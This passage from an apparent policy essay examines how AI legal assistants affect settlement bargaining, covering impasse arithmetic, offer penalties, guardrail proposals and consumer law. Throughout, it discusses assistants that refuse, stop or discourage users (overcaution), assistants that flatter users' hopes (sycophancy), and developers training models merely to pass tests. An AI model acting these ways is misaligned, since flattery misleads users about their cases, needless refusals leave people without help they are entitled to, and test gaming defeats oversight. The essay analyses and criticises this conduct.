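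The problem isn't confined to small models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Developers should therefore test for both errors before releasing a model. The role-swap test would work for this. Stanford Law School has its own test, which measures sensitivity to users' preferences, and proposes holding back any model that fails it.

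### One estimate for both sides

If the builder and the homeowner use the same neutral service, it can hear both accounts, let each of them correct the other's, and give them one estimate. This could directly narrow the gap between their own estimates. With the MBA students' level of bias and the builder's trial costs, the calculated impasse rate was 34%. It would fall to about 18% if both sides moved a quarter of the way towards a shared estimate, and to about 3% if they moved halfway.

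The shared estimate can prevent impasse even if it's inaccurate. If the service tells both sides that the builder has an 80% chance of winning when she really has 50%, they can still settle, but the homeowner will pay too much. The main danger of a poor neutral service is therefore an unfair price. That risk would be greater if landlords paid for the service and could switch to another when they disliked its estimates, or if it favoured whoever wrote the more polished account.

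In Yang and Nyarko's experiment, most pairs accepted a revised deal from an assistant that had interviewed both sides. Australia's Fair Work Commission reports promising early results from having its staff contact both parties. Neither the experiment nor the Commission's staff gave the two sides a shared forecast of a judgment, so it is uncertain how far people would move towards such a forecast. They may resist it less than they would an opponent's offer.

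AI could also mediate without forecasting the outcome. Each side could privately tell a service the worst settlement it would accept, and the service could propose a figure if the two ranges overlapped. This would help people who can settle but are bluffing or too angry to talk. It would not help if inflated estimates had already eliminated the overlap, because no figure would then be acceptable to both sides. Users would also have a reason to misstate their limits if they knew the service proposed the midpoint. A mediator that also gave a neutral estimate could correct inflated estimates, but users would still have that reason to misstate their limits.

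### Penalties for refusing an offer

Some courts penalise a party for refusing a reasonable offer. In American federal courts, a plaintiff who rejects a defendant's formal offer and then wins less must pay the costs incurred after the offer, though these usually don't include lawyers' fees. The equivalent English rule, Part 36, can shift much of the legal bill in larger cases. Such rules make failing to settle more expensive for whoever misjudged the case, so they look like a remedy for overconfidence.

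Rules that penalize a party for refusing a settlement offer may not work well when the two sides disagree about who will win. Suppose a homeowner sues a builder for $100,000, and a trial would cost each of them $15,000. She puts her chance of winning at 78%, and he puts it at 50%. Without a penalty, she will accept as little as $63,000 and he will pay up to $65,000, so they can settle. Now suppose she must pay his trial costs if she refuses his offer and then loses. Her minimum falls to $59,700, because she sees only a 22% chance of having to pay them. His maximum falls to $57,500, because he sees a 50% chance that she will pay them, so they can no longer settle.

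In general, the rule changes the settlement condition to:

(p − d)(J + Cd) ≤ Cp + Cd

The largest gap that still allows a settlement falls from 30 percentage points to 26 because, as under the loser-pays rule, optimists expect the other side to pay. A penalty could still encourage settlement by frightening people who dislike risk or by making them check their forecasts. But it would hurt people without lawyers most, since they might owe a professional opponent's fees after following a chatbot's advice. An assistant should at least explain the penalty before a user refuses a formal offer.

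### Rules for chatbots that give legal advice

Stanford Law School's post on sycophancy proposes a guardrail with two triggers. When the assistant is about to recommend an action or produce a document for the user to file or sign, it would ask for missing facts about the jurisdiction, separate the user's claims from the record, raise counterarguments and state its confidence carefully. If the user mentions a deadline, possible criminal charges, a final judgment against them or an existing lawyer, the assistant would stop the task and direct the user to a licensed lawyer.

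The steps after the first trigger closely resemble the conversational remedies above, and they come just before a user sends a demand, when they could still affect bargaining. The second trigger is harder to justify when the user can't afford a lawyer. Most legal claims have a filing deadline, so this trigger could apply in nearly every dispute. A dismissed worker in Australia has 21 days to apply to the Fair Work Commission, and she could lose her claim if the assistant stopped when she mentioned the deadline. It should at least tell her how to meet the deadline and where to find free help. Stopping whenever a user has a lawyer would also block reasonable second opinions. The post doesn't report any trial of the design.

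Laws against practising law without a licence are a less precise remedy. In Illinois, legal practice includes giving advice and preparing court documents. A Stanford Law School post interprets the limit as the point where a system applies the law to a user's own circumstances. A candid estimate of the tenant's chances would reach that limit just as a flattering one would, so a strict ban would also remove the neutral forecasts that could help people settle. The post argues that refusing at that point is premature, because for some people a personalised explanation is the only legal help readily available.

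Nippon has asked the court to stop OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. The post points out that to grant this, a judge would have to specify which outputs ChatGPT must refuse and how to measure compliance, which courts are poorly placed to do. A legal duty to pass a published test, such as a limit on the role-swap gap, would be easier to check and target the harm more directly. But developers might train their models to pass the test without improving the models' advice, so regulators would need to keep some test cases secret.

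Consumer law offers another way to reduce the harm. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, issued a proposed policy statement on the suppression of accuracy in AI systems. According to a Stanford Law School post, the statement says a company can deceive consumers by steering a model towards objectives they didn't ask for without telling them. The statement is mainly about state AI laws that the FTC thinks push developers to alter accurate outputs, and it doesn't mention sycophancy. The post infers that it could apply to models that agree with users to keep them talking, but acknowledges that a claim would still require proof of a misleading statement or omission that mattered to a reasonable consumer.

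Even if the FTC adopted that reading, a developer might comply by disclosing that its assistant tends to agree with users. Such a notice might change little, since warnings about bias had no effect in the laboratory. The statement could also discourage some remedies, such as state laws that make developers liable for encouraging hopeless lawsuits. Under such a law, developers might protect themselves by having their assistants understate every user's chances of winning, which is close to what the FTC objects to.

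### Refusals, pessimism and advocacy

Refusing to discuss a user's case keeps an assistant from inflating her estimate, but also from correcting it. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, some people told Claude they had turned to AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. If Claude refused to help, some would ask a friend who knows less law and is just as keen to agree. Others would drop good claims or accept whatever the other side offered.

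An assistant that makes users too pessimistic could do similar damage, and a developer that looked only at the settlement rate would count it as an improvement. In the builder's dispute, suppose an assistant lowers her estimate of her chance of winning by ten percentage points and the homeowner doesn't use one. The impasse rate falls from 7% to about 2%. But if her true chance is 50%, she will now accept as little as $25,000 instead of $35,000, and an even split of the settlement range gives her $45,000 instead of $50,000.

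The weaker party would often bear the loss. A tenant may have only the assistant's forecast, while a landlord with 200 flats knows how similar cases ended. If the assistant understates her chances, the landlord can settle cheaply without doing anything wrong. Developers should therefore check both whether users settle and whether they accept less than their claims are worth.

Many users also want someone to argue for them, and writing a persuasive letter when asked is not sycophantic. The tenant's letter can demand the full $2,400, stress her text message and leave out any weaknesses she has no duty to disclose. The harm arises if the assistant lets her take the letter as its opinion of her case. This is a real risk because models accept a user's claim more readily when writing something that assumes it.

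An assistant helping a tenant in a dispute could write both a letter for the landlord and a private note for the tenant. The note would give her estimated chance of winning, the strongest point against her and the lowest offer worth accepting. A good lawyer similarly argues confidently for a client in public and warns her in private. But a court might let the landlord see the note, so the assistant should tell the tenant this before she asks for it.

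The assistant should make the estimate from the neutral account before it drafts the letter. Law students came to believe in the side they were assigned to argue, and models debating each other became more confident as the debate went on. The tenant should also read the note before the letter, since a forceful letter in her own name may persuade her as well as the landlord.
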